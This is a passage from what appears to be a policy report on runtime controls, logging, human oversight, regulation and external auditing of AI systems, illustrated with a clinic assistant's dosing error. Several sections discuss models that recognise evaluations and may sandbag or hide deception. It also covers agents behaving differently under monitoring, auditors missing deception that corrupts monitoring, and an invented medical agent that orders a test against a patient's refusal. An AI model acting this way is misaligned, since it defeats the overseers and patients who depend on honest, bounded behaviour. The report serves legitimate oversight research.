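The ratings are also largely one person's judgement. A second rater independently scored seven of the twenty mechanisms, agreed exactly on five, and was one step more cautious on the other two, signed tool calls and visible reasoning. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.74 with partial credit for near misses and 0.53 without it. With only seven items, changing one rating would move the higher figure by about 0.13.

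### Whom the controls can stop

A filter that stops a careless parent may not stop an intelligence service. Ansari therefore rated each mechanism against four kinds of adversary (a developer, a deployer, a user and someone who fine-tunes the model) at three levels of resources. Nobody independently checked this second set of ratings.

The controls work best against users, because vendors built many of them to guard against them. Thirteen of the twenty are adequate against a user with few resources, such as a teenager trying to trick the clinic's assistant. Only six are adequate against a user with moderate resources, and three against a highly capable one.

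The number of mechanisms that are adequate against deployers falls from nine to two to none as the deployer becomes more capable. Against a highly capable state-level deployer, 17 of the 20 are inadequate, because such a state can run the model in its own data centre, where no vendor can count its requests, filter its outputs or suspend its account. Attestation, signed tool calls and rate limits offer partial protection. Rate limits do so because the state might still need a commercial platform to operate at scale.

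This result is less damaging to ordinary regulation than it sounds. A health regulator mostly deals with clinics that are careless or want to save money, and all seven enforcement mechanisms are adequate against a deployer with few resources. Against a hostile state, governments would need other tools, such as controls on chips. The seven mechanisms have the same limit against anyone who runs an open-weight model on a private machine.

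Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside the weights. Controls outside the model, such as the limits on the clinic's calendar account, can survive as long as the attacker doesn't also control the service that runs the model. A rule that specifies an external control is therefore safer than one that requires the model to behave well.

### What a log costs in privacy

The father's message contains his daughter's weight, her symptoms and the medicine she took. To investigate a wrong dose, the clinic needs to keep that text and the conversations of every family that received good advice. Ansari writes that a law requiring officials to monitor individual queries would resemble communications surveillance more than financial reporting, and that whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring for effective enforcement is unresolved.

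The clinic could reduce the intrusion by keeping some details for less time than others. It might keep the time, the model version and the list of tool calls for two years, but delete the text after six months unless a nurse had flagged it. Once the text was deleted, the clinic could still confirm that the assistant opened an outdated leaflet on a particular evening, but not that it told the father "7.5 millilitres".

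OpenAI also lets approved customers opt for zero data retention. A clinic may want this for confidentiality, but OpenAI would then be less likely to notice the same dosing error at fifty clinics. Outsiders also want access to logs. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* notes that courts hearing publishers' copyright claims against OpenAI issued preservation orders in 2025 that affected the chat records of people with no part in the dispute.

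Sealed hardware could reduce the conflict between privacy and inspection by letting an inspector verify which model and filter processed a conversation without reading it. However, the large vendors' standard services don't yet offer this, and Ansari finds that no legal framework exists for requiring it in a form that protects privacy.

Thorough monitoring can also create legal risk for the company that does it. Chris Reed and colleagues observe in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that a firm that monitors very little can plausibly claim ignorance of a fault, while one that monitors carefully creates evidence that it knew. That evidence may trigger duties under several laws at once. A legal minimum for logging would make it harder to claim ignorance. Ansari also points to aviation, which separates incident reporting from liability and has investigators independent of both airlines and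 regulators.

### The limits of human approval

When a person must approve each action, the strength of the safeguard depends on how many requests arrive and what the person can see. Suppose the receptionist approves 300 bookings a day and spends 20 seconds on each, or 100 minutes in total. If one booking in 300 is wrong, the receptionist will see about one error a day and may start approving bookings without reading them. Reed and colleagues warn of this rubber-stamping and consider the organisation responsible for preventing it through training and procedures.

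Even an attentive receptionist may lack the relevant facts, because the screen might show a routine appointment on Thursday without showing that the assistant overlooked three days of fever. Asking the assistant to explain its choice is of limited help, because a language model can give a plausible explanation that doesn't match how it reached the decision. Gardhouse and colleagues also cite research in which models often recognised that they were being tested, and warn that an agent may behave differently when it expects monitoring.

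Some failures can be seen only by looking at many actions together. Gardhouse and colleagues describe an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude found suitable suppliers but repeatedly sold metal cubes below cost and gave employees steep discounts when they asked. A later version with better oversight did well at Anthropic's offices, then lost more than $1,000 at *The Wall Street Journal* and gave away a PlayStation. A manager reviewing each discount separately might have approved most of them, since a single discount is normal in business.

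Approval works better when a clinic reserves it for a few actions that are costly or hard to undo. Software can enforce simple limits on the rest, and somebody can review the totals each week. The clinic could also occasionally add a deliberately wrong booking to the queue to see whether the receptionist catches it. But oversight takes staff time, and Gardhouse and colleagues note that the burden can cancel out much of the benefit of an agent that works independently.

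### What EU law and Singapore's framework ask for

The EU's AI Act covers runtime control mainly through its duties for high-risk systems, which have been postponed. Article 12 requires providers to build systems that automatically record events throughout their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and trace what happened. Article 14 requires providers to design systems that people can oversee effectively. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, recognise their own tendency to trust it too much, override its output, and stop it.

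After the system goes on sale, Article 72 requires the provider to keep collecting and analysing data about its performance, including data from deployers, and to check that the system still complies with the Act. If the clinic's assistant were a high-risk triage system, the software firm would have to plan how to learn about wrong decisions at all 20 clinics.

A provider can build an oversight measure into the product or describe one for the deployer to implement. Gardhouse and colleagues identify a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out, and they doubt that the deployer's general duty to follow instructions clearly extends to setting up a complex oversight process. For example, the provider might write that a nurse should check every urgent case, but the clinic might appoint a trained nurse who has no time to do so. The clinic would have less discretion if the product blocked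 urgent decisions until the nurse approved them.

The three articles may not cover an agent, because the Act's list of high-risk uses includes emergency triage but not ordinary appointment booking, and many agents have no fixed purpose. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026, as Gardhouse and colleagues summarise them, would treat a general-purpose system as high-risk unless its provider explicitly excluded high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer alone wouldn't be enough if the provider's other materials showed that such uses were feasible and foreseeable.

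Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published guidance specifically for agents, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, in January 2026. Under the framework, organisations should limit an agent's tools, data and independence before they deploy it, and decide when a person must approve its actions. They should also test and monitor the agent, tell users what it can do, and train them to use it responsibly.

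This advice fits the clinic's assistant more closely than the EU articles do, because it starts from what the assistant is allowed to do in the calendar. But the framework is voluntary, so an organisation faces no penalty merely for ignoring it, though it remains responsible under Singapore's other laws for what its agents do.

### Which layers the laws reach

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, by Narayana Darapaneni and colleagues, divides an AI system into eight layers and scores how far each of six regimes covers each layer. A score of 0 means no provision, 1 means indirect rules or voluntary guidance, 2 means a general duty, and 3 means a specific, enforceable duty. The table gives the scores for every regime except ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation.

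| Layer | EU AI Act | India's data protection law | US NIST framework | China's AI rules | US federal and state law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source data | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Retrieved documents | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Model | 3 | 1 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Output | 2 | 0 | 3 | 3 | 1 |
| Memory | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Agent | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Action | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Feedback | 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |

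The agent layer has the lowest average across all six regimes, 0.3, compared with 0.8 for the action layer and 2.3 for both the source data and model layers. It concerns delegated authority, such as what an assistant may decide for the clinic and whether it may pass a task to another agent. Darapaneni and colleagues found no instrument that defines such authority or requires authorisation for each action.

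The scores are interpretations of legal texts, and readers are invited to change any they disagree with. Some are open to dispute. The American NIST framework is voluntary, so under the scale it should score no more than 1 on any layer, yet it gets a 3 for the model and for output. Correcting its scores would lower the average for the model from 2.3 to 2.0 and for source data to about 2.2. China gets a 0 for agents even though one of its frameworks names them, while the NIST framework gets a 1 for mentioning them.

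The EU's 0 for agents also looks slightly too low, because its voluntary Code of Practice asks developers to test models as parts of agents and consider whether AI systems might collude. Giving both the EU and China a 1 would raise the agent average to about 0.7, still the lowest of the eight. The gap between the layers therefore remains, though the method is not precise enough to justify the decimals.

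To show why the gap matters, Darapaneni and colleagues propose a test for systems that are "compliant yet ungoverned" at a particular layer. A system fits this description if three things are true:

- It satisfies every legal instrument that applies to it.
- No instrument imposes a duty specific to that layer.
- A harm could begin at that layer that the satisfied instruments would neither have prevented nor recorded.

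Darapaneni and colleagues give the example of MedScan AI, an invented system that reads chest X-rays and orders follow-up tests itself at an Indian health centre with no doctor on duty. It retrieves a note that the patient declines further testing but orders the test anyway. Even if the system met every rule about its data and accuracy, nobody was required to specify whose instructions it should follow or record which instruction led to the order. Darapaneni and colleagues propose that the deployer list the findings on which the system may act, check each order against that list, record the source of the instruction, and halt the system if an update changes what it orders.

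The test describes missing preventive duties well, but "ungoverned" overstates the result, because general laws can hold an organisation responsible for an agent without mentioning agents. Reed and colleagues recount how the Dutch tax authority marked thousands of benefit applicants as suspected fraudsters and then argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The data protection authority rejected this defence. A patient who received an unwanted medical test might likewise have a claim against the health centre, but only afterwards.

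Laws for particular industries also cover actions that general AI laws miss. Darapaneni and colleagues note that American lenders must give specific reasons for refusing credit, whether a person or a model made the decision, and that EU investment firms must have controls and testing for automated trading. These duties apply to the act, whatever technology is used. But Darapaneni and colleagues find no financial rule that covers an agent with authority to trade through other firms' agents.

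### When nobody sees the whole chain

Suppose the father's second question leads to a wrong dose. The developer knows its model tends to answer quickly, the firm knows its prompt discourages long replies, and the clinic knows its leaflet is old. Each fact might seem minor to the party that knows it, and only the combination causes the error. Reed and colleagues argue that the organisation using an agent often has the legal duty but lacks both the knowledge and the control needed to fulfil it.

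They would keep that organisation primarily responsible but bring its suppliers into the regulatory system, for example through contracts. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority already requires financial firms to ensure that outsourcing suppliers disclose important developments, cooperate with the regulator and allow access to data and premises. Suppliers responded by offering the industry special terms. A health regulator could impose similar duties, so that a small clinic wouldn't have to bargain alone with a large AI company. Reed and colleagues expect suppliers to resist making such promises about AI agents, whose actions are hard to predict.

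Another way is to regulate the suppliers themselves. The British Treasury can designate a company as a "critical third party" if its failure could threaten the financial system. The company must then submit annual self-assessments, test how it would cope with disruption and take part in incident exercises. This approach suits a developer whose model runs in hundreds of banks, but it addresses financial stability more than errors affecting individual customers. If every country did the same for every industry, a developer would face many overlapping and sometimes contradictory rules.

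Reed and colleagues also suggest judging an agent's conduct by whether it performs at least as well as a human would in the same situation. British law already sets a comparable standard for self-driving vehicles. In the clinic's case, a court could ask whether a competent pharmacist would have stated a volume without asking for the strength on the bottle. The comparison is harder for work that no person does, such as making thousands of small trading decisions a second.

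Finally, Reed and colleagues want regulators to supervise agents while they operate, using live logs and test results. Only automation could handle that volume of data, and a review for the Financial Conduct Authority has recommended that the regulator develop its own AI supervisors. An AI supervisor could detect, for example, that twenty clinics had changed their dosing advice on the same morning. But it might have the same blind spots as the systems it monitors, especially if both run on the same model. Microsoft, which sells AI services, funded the research, though the proposals would increase the obligations of companies like it.

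Gardhouse and colleagues are more sceptical that disclosure can solve the problem. A developer can describe its model's known faults, but some risks arise only after a firm connects the model to particular tools and uses it in a particular setting. Risk management therefore has to continue during use. They still want developers to handle some risks for everyone, such as a model's tendency to reproduce sensitive training data.

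They also doubt that public authorities can intervene in time. The Act divides enforcement between national authorities and the EU's AI Office, so when an agent is faulty, the authorities may have to settle who has jurisdiction before anyone can act. Periodic checks also give officials little chance to oversee an agent that finishes its work between checks.

A shared reference number would help with part of this. If the clinic, the firm and the developer attached the same number to the father's question, an investigator could join their three logs and see which leaflet, prompt and model version produced the answer. Each could keep its logs private until an incident gave the investigator legal grounds to request that entry. The developer would have to keep its entry for longer than 30 days.

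## What can outside assurance establish?

An investigator can combine three companies' logs to reconstruct a wrong answer after a family has received it. A clinic choosing an assistant needs evidence beforehand, but it can't examine the developer's model or the software firm's records itself. It has to trust what the companies tell it or find someone independent who has examined them. External assurance is evidence about a system or its developer that an independent body has produced or checked.

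Outside assurance is most useful where a regulator can't write a rule as precise as a maximum dose of paracetamol for a child. Officials can't yet name a test score that makes a general-purpose model safe enough to release, and new models would soon make any score obsolete. But they can require the developer to explain which risks it has considered and how it keeps them low, and require an outsider to check the explanation. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power call a full version of such an explanation a safety case, meaning a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe.

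Someone still has to set the standard that auditors apply. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) give the example of a company that claims only to have thought about safety before releasing a system. An auditor could confirm that claim without making anyone safer. They therefore want auditors to judge companies against the law and good industry practice, as well as the companies' own promises.

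### Four kinds of checking

People often use "audit", "evaluation", "certification" and "inspection" loosely, but the four activities support different claims:

| Activity | What happens | A claim it could support about the clinic's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Testers measure how a model or system behaves | It asked for the syrup's strength in 970 of 1,000 test conversations |
| Audit | A qualified outsider gathers evidence systematically and compares it with a company's claims or a standard | The firm tested every new prompt before release, as its policy requires |
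| Certification | A recognised body attests that a product or organisation meets a published standard | The firm met the standard on 1 March |
| Inspection | An official uses legal powers to examine premises, records or a running system | On the day of the visit, the assistant's account could not cancel bookings |

No evaluation, audit or certificate supports the claim that the assistant is unconditionally safe. An audit may include evaluations and may lead to a certificate, but certification also needs a standard fixed in advance and institutions that protect the integrity of the process.

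*A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) sets out the steps between a law and a certificate. If a law requires AI to be fair, a standards body has to define fairness in testable terms and agree on a test procedure. Researchers and companies then build the tools, and only after that can a certifier attest that a system passed. In many areas some of these steps are missing. Agarwal and Nene found that most countries have no legal mandate, common categories or certification for reporting AI incidents.

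A certificate can also cover less than a buyer assumes. The software firm could meet the ISO/IEC 42001 management standard by assigning responsibilities, reviewing risks and keeping records, but its assistant could still tell the father "7.5 millilitres".

### Three levels of audit

Early AI audits mostly examined software with one purpose, such as recruitment or medical diagnosis. *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023) adapts auditing to models with many uses by dividing the work among three levels.

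A *governance audit* examines the developer as an organisation. Auditors review how it manages quality and risk, compile a record of how the model was developed, and establish who is responsible for what. They need access to staff, premises and confidential records.

A *model audit* tests the model after its initial training, before anyone builds a product on it. Auditors need to manipulate the model and review its training data, but they don't need to see how the company runs. Mökander and colleagues recommend testing at least the model's performance, its response to unexpected input, its tendency to leak training data, and its truthfulness. One test of truthfulness has 817 questions on 38 subjects, but a high score doesn't show that a model is truthful in a specialised field such as children's medicine.

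An *application audit* examines whether a product's purpose is lawful, whether the product fits the uses the developer intended, and how it affects people once it is running. Auditors often need only queries and public information. For the clinic's assistant, they could check whether the developer had approved medical uses and then ask the assistant about both strengths of syrup.

Governance, model and application audits work best together. If model auditors report that a model tends to state doses too quickly, application auditors can check whether the firm's prompt corrects for it. If the clinic's logs show that the prompt often fails, governance auditors can ask whether the developer ever received that information. Mökander and colleagues would make governance and model audits compulsory for developers and use application audits more selectively. They left open who should do the audits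 and how to make companies act on the results.

### Auditing a whole company

Brundage and colleagues focus on developers whose systems are no more than a year behind the best, and mainly on those that keep their weights private. Several of them work for organisations that carry out AI assessments, so they have a stake in outside assessment, but they say openly that such assessments can show little today.

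Proponents of company-wide audits argue that an accurate finding about one product can mislead people about the rest of the company. Auditors may test the public chatbot while staff use a version with fewer safeguards. The filters may be excellent while the model's weights are stored on a poorly protected server. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may behave differently when it is connected to tools and left to work for hours.

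No single audit can examine everything, so Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) to tell readers how much to rely on a result:

| Level | Time and access | What auditors could detect | What they could still miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; queries to several versions, some internal documents | Dangerous abilities that standard tests bring out; glaring gaps in the paperwork | Differences between paperwork and practice; undisclosed systems |
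| AAL-2, moderate | Months or longer; a partial view of the model's workings, samples of logs, interviews | Careless practices; selective reporting of good results | Problems outside the samples; sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; weights, training data and all relevant staff | Most concealment; large undisclosed training runs | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, tests of hardware, surprise inspections | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden runs | Entirely new methods of evasion |

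At AAL-1, auditors might conclude that three weeks of queries produced no evidence that a model could reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. At AAL-2, they might add that they had repeated the company's tests and confirmed that it followed its release procedure. Both conclusions are much narrower than "this company is safe", and a reader who sees only the word "audited" can't tell which one the auditors reached.

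They very roughly estimate that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000–$600,000, an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more, and audits at the higher levels several million dollars a year. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January 2026 they thought AAL-3 might become possible in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, if heavy investment began soon. AAL-4 is meant for cases such as an agreement between the United States and China, where each side would expect the other to cheat.

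The proposal doesn't cover companies that only build on other people's models, so the clinic's software firm would need something like Mökander and colleagues' application audit. That audit would depend partly on the developer's audit, because the firm can't vouch for a model it can't examine.

### What each kind of access reveals

Documents are most useful for assessing training data and the company itself. Contracts and licences can show whether a developer paid for a set of books, and minutes and release checklists can show who approved a model and which warnings they had read. Documents are weaker evidence of what people do near a deadline. Interviews help, because an engineer may say that the team usually skips a step the policy requires. Neither source would reveal 250 poisoned documents in the training data that the developer had not noticed.

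**Queries** test the model and its configuration together. One wrong dose is enough to prove that a fault exists, but queries are much less useful for proving that there is none. Suppose an auditor asks the clinic's assistant 3,000 dosing questions and it handles every one correctly. If the questions are a fair sample of what parents ask, the auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.1%, using the statistical rule of thumb of dividing three by the number of trials. But if parents ask 20,000 such questions a month, the assistant could still give up to 20 dangerous answers in that time. To show a failure rate below one in a million, the auditor would need about three million correct answers in a row.

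Safeguards can also hide a model's capabilities. If a model refuses every question about pathogens, testers can't tell whether it could answer them, and a criminal may find a way around the refusal. Testers therefore ask for a "helpful-only" version, which the developer has not trained to refuse.

With black-box access, evaluators can only query the model. Gray-box access adds a partial view of the model's workings, such as its written reasoning or the probabilities it gives to possible next words. White-box access adds the weights and all internal activity. Auditors can then fine-tune the model to see whether a missing ability comes back, as O'Brien and colleagues did with their filtered models, or look for internal signs that the model is deliberately underperforming.

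**Training records** let auditors compare what a company says it trained with the computing power it used. Suppose a developer declares one training run of 9 × 10²⁴ operations, but its chips performed 1.2 × 10²⁵ over the same period. The unexplained quarter may have gone to failed experiments or to a model the developer didn't mention. The comparison depends on accurate records, and even honest companies find it hard to account for all their computing power. Auditors also can't yet get a full list of what a model will do from its weights.

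Deployment logs are the best evidence of runtime behaviour, because they contain real questions and the answers people received. An auditor could count how often the assistant gave a volume without asking about strength, and how often the filter caught it. The logs won't show whether the father followed the advice. They also won't include deleted conversations or anything that happens on a downloaded copy of the model, and a dishonest company could remove entries.

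### How much evaluators have seen, and what they found

In practice, most evaluators have had far less access than this. Brundage and colleagues reviewed evaluators' access up to January 2026 and found that most outsiders could only send queries to the model, often through the same interface as any customer. A few organisations got access before a release, but rarely more than a few weeks ahead. Evaluators rarely if ever saw training data, the model's internals or even basic documentation of how the developer had trained it. The deepest access the paper identifies consisted of queries, some confidential documents, the model's written reasoning, a version of the model without refusals, one staff interview and the company's formal assurances on particular points.

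Even this access was unreliable. Developers changed models in the middle of tests, set query limits too low for thorough work, or substituted weaker versions without notice when their servers were busy. They also often declined to promise not to train on the test questions, which could spoil the questions for later use.

Access had begun to improve by then. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on whether its models might sabotage people's work, and could say publicly whether the redactions were reasonable. Brundage and colleagues count this among the first AAL-1 audits. OpenAI let outsiders criticise drafts of its risk assessment for an open-weight model. OpenAI and Anthropic also tested each other's systems, though a competitor is not clearly an independent assessor.

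Outsiders have found faults that developers missed. The British and American government institutes found safety problems in tests before several releases, and the developers then fixed them. Mökander and colleagues cite an older study of commercial software that classified people's gender from photographs. The researchers needed only the software's answers to show that it was less accurate for women with darker skin, and the companies quickly improved it after the results were published.

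Nobody seems to know how often this happens. Calculating a useful rate would require evaluators to publish how many tests they ran, how many faults they found, and how many of those the developer already knew about. Their contracts are usually confidential, and some developers don't even name their evaluators. The examples show that outside testing can work, but they provide little information about how much the testers miss.

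### What the law requires so far

Illinois has gone furthest in requiring outside assurance. Its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which became law on 6 July 2026, resembles the Californian and New York laws, but Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) describes its independent audit as unique among the three. A developer must hire an outside auditor every year if it has a model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations and annual revenue above $500 million. This requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after the developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

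The auditor must have relevant expertise, and neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may pay the auditor but can't make the payment depend on the result. The developer must provide everything reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted versions of its public documents. It can require the auditor to read them on its premises and forbid copying.

The auditor's report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the Act, describe any material deviations, and assess in detail the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor must sign it. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. The state's emergency management agency and attorney general also receive the redacted version, so the developer and its auditor may be the only ones who read the unredacted report.

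Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as a move from disclosure to verification and compares it with the audits under the EU's Digital Services Act. X's experience under the Act shows why an audit's scope matters. The company's risk reports never mentioned Grok, so an auditor who checked only what the reports covered would have missed the cause of the scandal.

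The Illinois audit mainly checks whether a developer does what the Act and its own safety framework require. The Act doesn't expressly require the auditor to test a model, and it covers only catastrophic risks, which leaves out dosing errors. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), a first violation can cost up to $1 million and later ones up to $3 million, and only the attorney general can sue. By Brundage and colleagues' estimates, the first fine for skipping an audit could be less than the price of an AAL-2 audit. Damage to its reputation might deter a company more than the fine.

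The EU relies on its voluntary Code of Practice. After releasing a model with systemic risk, a developer that signs must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable versions, including ones with few safeguards, unless a similarly safe model is already available for study. The summary by artificialintelligenceact.eu adds that the developer may not train on the evaluators' questions without their consent, or retaliate against people who test in good faith and responsibly disclose what they find. Evaluators can normally publish their findings within 30 business days.

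Signatories must also undergo independent evaluations, but only as far as they can find qualified evaluators. The Code also requires developers to make somebody responsible for "risk assurance", one of four roles described in the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). But Brundage and colleagues don't regard a company's own audit department as independent enough to reassure outsiders.

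Google would prefer a national body. In *Read our white paper on a pragmatic approach to AI governance*, Walker (2026) proposes an independent organisation, backed by industry and overseen by the federal government, to set safety standards for frontier models and verify voluntary audits. Existing laws, updated where necessary, would cover widely used applications. The body could revise its standards faster than Congress can amend a law, and it would give auditors a better benchmark than each company's own promises.

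A weakness of Google's plan is that the audits would be voluntary. Careful companies would pay for them, but the companies most in need of an audit could decline. Industry backing would also be a problem if it gave developers control over the standards. The plan might not satisfy Illinois either, because an earlier text of the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0315* let developers comply through an equivalent federal rule only if that rule required independent audits. The SAFE AI Act would not rely on companies volunteering, because it would place government evaluators inside them.

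### Auditors who depend on their clients

An auditor who wants to be hired again has a reason to be lenient. Before it collapsed in 2001, Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting, so the firm was sometimes checking work it had helped to design. Mökander and colleagues prefer auditors who help developers improve their models, but this carries a similar risk, since an auditor who recommended a filter may be slow to report that it doesn't work.

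Aviation shows the risk of letting a company check its own products. By the time of the Boeing 737 MAX, American regulators had delegated so much that Boeing certified 96% of the aircraft's parts. In internal surveys, 39% of the employees who were supposed to represent the regulator reported undue pressure, and 29% feared consequences if they raised concerns. After two crashes killed 346 people, Congress limited self-certification of critical systems.

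The Illinois rule against payment by results deals with the crudest form of the problem, but a developer can still replace a strict auditor with a more lenient one the following year. Accountants often treat a client as a threat to independence once it provides 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. A firm needs at least seven clients to keep each below 15%, and an auditor that specialises in frontier AI may struggle to find that many.

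Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, a fund run by the regulator or a levy on the industry could pay auditors instead. They also want waiting periods before people move between developers and auditors, and an "auditor of auditors" like the board the United States created after Enron, which can inspect and punish audit firms. Its inspectors still find firms completing checklists mechanically and overlooking detail, so supervision has helped expose the problem but has not fixed it.

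The evidence for changing who pays auditors is better. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a field experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. For some factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat a sample of the measurements. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much the payment mattered by itself. It is also easier to re-measure smoke from a chimney than to recheck whether a model is dangerous. But random assignment and repeat checks would be feasible for AI, and the Illinois law includes neither.

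### Too few people who can do it

Brundage and colleagues estimate that a few hundred people work full-time on independent safety evaluation of frontier AI. METR has between 21 and 50 staff, and Apollo Research, which specialises in deception by AI models, has 15 to 20. The UK's AI Security Institute has more than 100 technical staff. Money is less of an obstacle for the developers, since $1 million is at most 0.2% of the revenue of any company that Illinois covers. Recruiting evaluators is harder, because developers can pay the same experts more than an auditor or a government can.

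One remedy is for a lead auditor to take responsibility for the whole report and hire specialists in biology, computer security or corporate governance for the parts it can't do. Accreditation would help buyers tell which auditors have the expertise they advertise. Former employees of developers could do technical work under someone else's direction, so that the audit could use their knowledge without letting them judge a former employer.

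Product safety gives some reason for optimism. Independent laboratories test products from toys to electronics, and one of them, UL, has its mark on 22 billion products a year. New laboratories still appear when a new kind of product needs testing. But the industry took many decades to grow and often needed legal mandates before all manufacturers would take part. If Illinois creates demand faster than competent auditors appear, developers may get quick, superficial audits that satisfy the law.

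### Models that can tell they are being tested

An evaluation is a poor guide if the model behaves better during it than afterwards. Needham, Edkins and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated*, asked models to tell test conversations from real ones. Given one of each, the best model would have ranked them correctly about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people and 50% for guessing. The models of late 2026 are much more capable. A model that can recognise a test has an opportunity to game it, though it won't necessarily do so. It might hide a tendency to deceive, or deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging.

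This objection is more serious than the shortage of auditors, because asking more questions doesn't resolve it. The 3,000 correct dosing answers support a failure rate below 0.1% only if the assistant answers auditors the same way it answers parents. That is probably a safe assumption for ordinary dosing errors, since the assistant has no evident reason to behave differently, but it is much less safe for sabotage or deception.

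Auditors can make their tests look more like real use, for example by basing them on logged conversations. They can also look inside the model for signs that it has recognised a test or is underperforming, which requires at least gray-box access. Brundage and colleagues include such work in AAL-2, but nobody has shown that it catches sandbagging reliably. Finally, auditors can compare test results with deployment logs, because a large difference would suggest that the tests were misleading.

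Software in Volkswagen's diesel cars detected laboratory emissions tests and cut pollution only during those tests. Official tests missed this for years, and researchers helped expose it by measuring emissions on ordinary roads. An AI auditor who sees only a test version of a model could similarly miss how the deployed version behaves. Logs are the closest equivalent to a road test, but they come too late to prevent a catastrophe on the first day of use.

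### Results that expire

Even an honest and competent audit describes a system that may soon change. A new tool, a looser filter or a different system prompt can make the findings wrong even if the model stays the same. An annual audit would almost certainly have missed the faulty Grok update that was live for 16 hours.

Brundage and colleagues propose more frequent checks for things that change faster. Auditors would review a company's governance once or twice a year, examine major releases and incidents as they happen, and use software to monitor filters, prompts and the model's behaviour continuously. A certificate would name the model version and settings it covers, and would lapse or go under review if any of these changed materially. Auditors could also compare the statistical pattern of a product's answers with that of the model they tested, which might reveal that the company had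 substituted a different model.

In some other industries, obligations continue after approval. An airline must apply for an amendment if it changes its operations so much that it no longer meets the terms of its approval, and companies with information-security certificates must maintain their controls between audits. However, aircraft change far less often than chatbots, and AI auditors have not agreed on how large a change should trigger a new review.

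A rule that cancelled the certificate after every edit would do harm, because the clinic might leave an outdated leaflet in place for weeks to avoid paying for another audit. A better rule would let the firm replace the leaflet at once, provided the assistant then passed a fixed set of dosing questions, and would bring the auditor back when the developer replaced the model.

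## Is it enough to regulate deployment?

Regular audits of the clinic's assistant could catch many dosing errors without any law that binds the model's developer. Some writers want governments to take this approach to AI in general, regulating what organisations do with general-purpose models but not how developers make them.

### The case for regulating use

A February 2026 essay in IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, gave three reasons to regulate deployment: harm is visible when models are used, sector regulators already exist, and digital models are hard to license.

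The paracetamol case supports the first two arguments. A model's weights harm nobody while they sit on a server, but once a clinic uses the model, its wrong answers can be counted. A health regulator already knows what a dangerous dose is and has power over clinics. A new agency for AI models would have to learn medicine, lending and recruitment before it could match the agencies that already supervise those fields. Governments can license power stations because they are hard to copy, but anyone who has a model's weights can post them from another country, so a licence might burden only the developers who apply for it.

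Testing before release also can't cover every harmful use, however good the tests are. An opinion piece in Fortune (2026) points out that regulators would have to anticipate every harmful task, tool and setting, including tools that don't yet exist when they certify the model. It proposes a "safety management system", under which companies continuously evaluate how their AI behaves in the real world.

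Another argument is economic. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2024), warned that if the law makes the creators of general-purpose tools liable for misuse, only big companies with large legal teams will be able to create them. Howard would regulate high-risk applications, in areas such as healthcare, criminal justice and critical infrastructure. Such rules can be strict. A government could require months of trials for emergency triage and nothing for a recipe assistant, which avoids the shallowness that Wang and colleagues criticise in rules on models.

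The case for regulating only deployment assumes that developers will keep making their models safe even though the law binds only their customers, and that models won't cause serious harm before they have customers. It also assumes that deployers will be within reach of the law and will leave the models' safeguards in place.

### How a weak rule can make a product less safe

Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025), in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*, examine the first assumption with a game between a developer and a downstream firm that adapts its model. The game has four steps:

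1. A regulator announces a minimum level of safety for the developer, the firm or both.
2. The two companies agree how to split the revenue from the finished product.
3. The developer builds the model and chooses how safe to make it.
4. The firm adds as much further safety as it wants, or as much as the law requires, and sells the product.

Either company can drop out, in which case both earn nothing. In the simplest version, safety is a single number. Call it s₀ when the developer hands over the model and s₁ in the finished product. The companies' profits are:

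Developer: δ × r × s₁ − c₀ × s₀²

Firm: (1 − δ) × r × s₁ − c₁ × (s₁ − s₀)²

Here r is the revenue per unit of safety, δ is the developer's share of that revenue, and c₀ and c₁ set the costs. Costs grow with the square of the improvement, so each further improvement costs more than the one before.

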